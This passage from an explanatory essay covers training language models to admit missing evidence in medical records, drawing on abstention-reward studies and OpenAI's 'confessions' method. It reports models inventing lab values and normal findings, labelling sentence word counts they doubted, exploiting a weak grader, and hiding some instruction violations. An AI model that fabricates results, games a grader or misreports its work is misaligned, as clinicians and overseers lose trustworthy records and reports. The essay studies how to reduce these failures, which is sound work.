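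*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that can search for information, has a similar weakness. It estimates the chance that the model can answer a question, sets the base reward for abstaining at one minus that chance, and reduces the reward if the model abstains too often overall. If 95% of patients have normal heart sounds, a model that always writes "normal" appears able to answer, so leaving a gap would earn only 0.05.

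The abstention trap may be less dangerous for records than for trivia. When the result is in the notes, even a small model can usually copy it, so groups with right answers would be common from the start. A developer could train on the pairs of inputs described earlier, with and without the result, and would quickly see if the model was leaving gaps in both.

### Reporting an invention afterwards

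*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a method for training a model to report what was wrong with its answer. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and is then asked for a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. This reward never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

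In one example of invented measurements, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although it had written in its reasoning that it might not get the counts exactly right. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model hid or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time and 44% if it broke them 10% of the time.

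The researchers also deliberately used a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. The answers got worse as the model being trained learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that this is because a truthful account is usually easier to write than a false one that would convince the grader. It calls the work a proof of concept because the training was small in scale.

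In a good confession about the potassium line, the model would report that it wrote 4.1 without having seen a result. This could work well for models like GPT-5.5, which noticed missing evidence when it wrote prose but made up values when a form required them. The software would have to request the confession before anyone saw the draft and replace the number with a marked gap. If the confession only went into a log, the family doctor would still read 4.1 as a measurement.

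A model is less likely to confess to an invented normal finding such as "no masses found". According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized its mistake. A model that adds a normal examination out of habit may not realize it either. The developer could ask the model to quote evidence from the transcript for each finding, so that it has to look for the examination there.

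### From quiz questions to records

Some of this training carries over to new kinds of question. Wei and colleagues tested their model on school mathematics, which was not in its training data. The model got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training, and made fewer errors. A model they had fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer declined 91.3% of the same problems. Gao and colleagues trained on general factual questions and tested on biomedical ones. Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and its right answers rose slightly.

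This is only indirect evidence about notes, forms and minutes, because the main tests in all these studies use questions with one short answer that a grader can check. Damani and colleagues' work with missing paragraphs comes closest, but the model had to state its confidence, not leave a gap in a document. Honesty about missing evidence can also vary by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, invented reactions to a social media post but did not invent a customer's words.

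Longer documents also make the reward harder to design. Gao and colleagues write that three categories suit long or open-ended text less well than short answers. GRPO, as Wei and colleagues use it, gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose one discharge summary has 49 good lines and an invented potassium value, and the others in its group have more mistakes. That summary gets a positive advantage, so training makes all of it more probable, including the invented value. Scoring each line separately would avoid this.

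As with training labels, the grader should count a value as wrong whenever the input doesn't support it, even if it matches the doctor's summary. With the three-way reward, an unsupported value then always scores lower than a gap, however likely it is to be true. Without this rule, and with a penalty below 19, the model would learn to write "normal" heart sounds for every patient.

Under the same rule, an unsupported "4.1 mmol/L" would always count as wrong, so the confidence reward would be highest when the model gave it a confidence of 0. That earns exactly as much as marking the gap. To break the tie, the developer would have to add a small reward for marking the gap, given only when the result is missing from the input.
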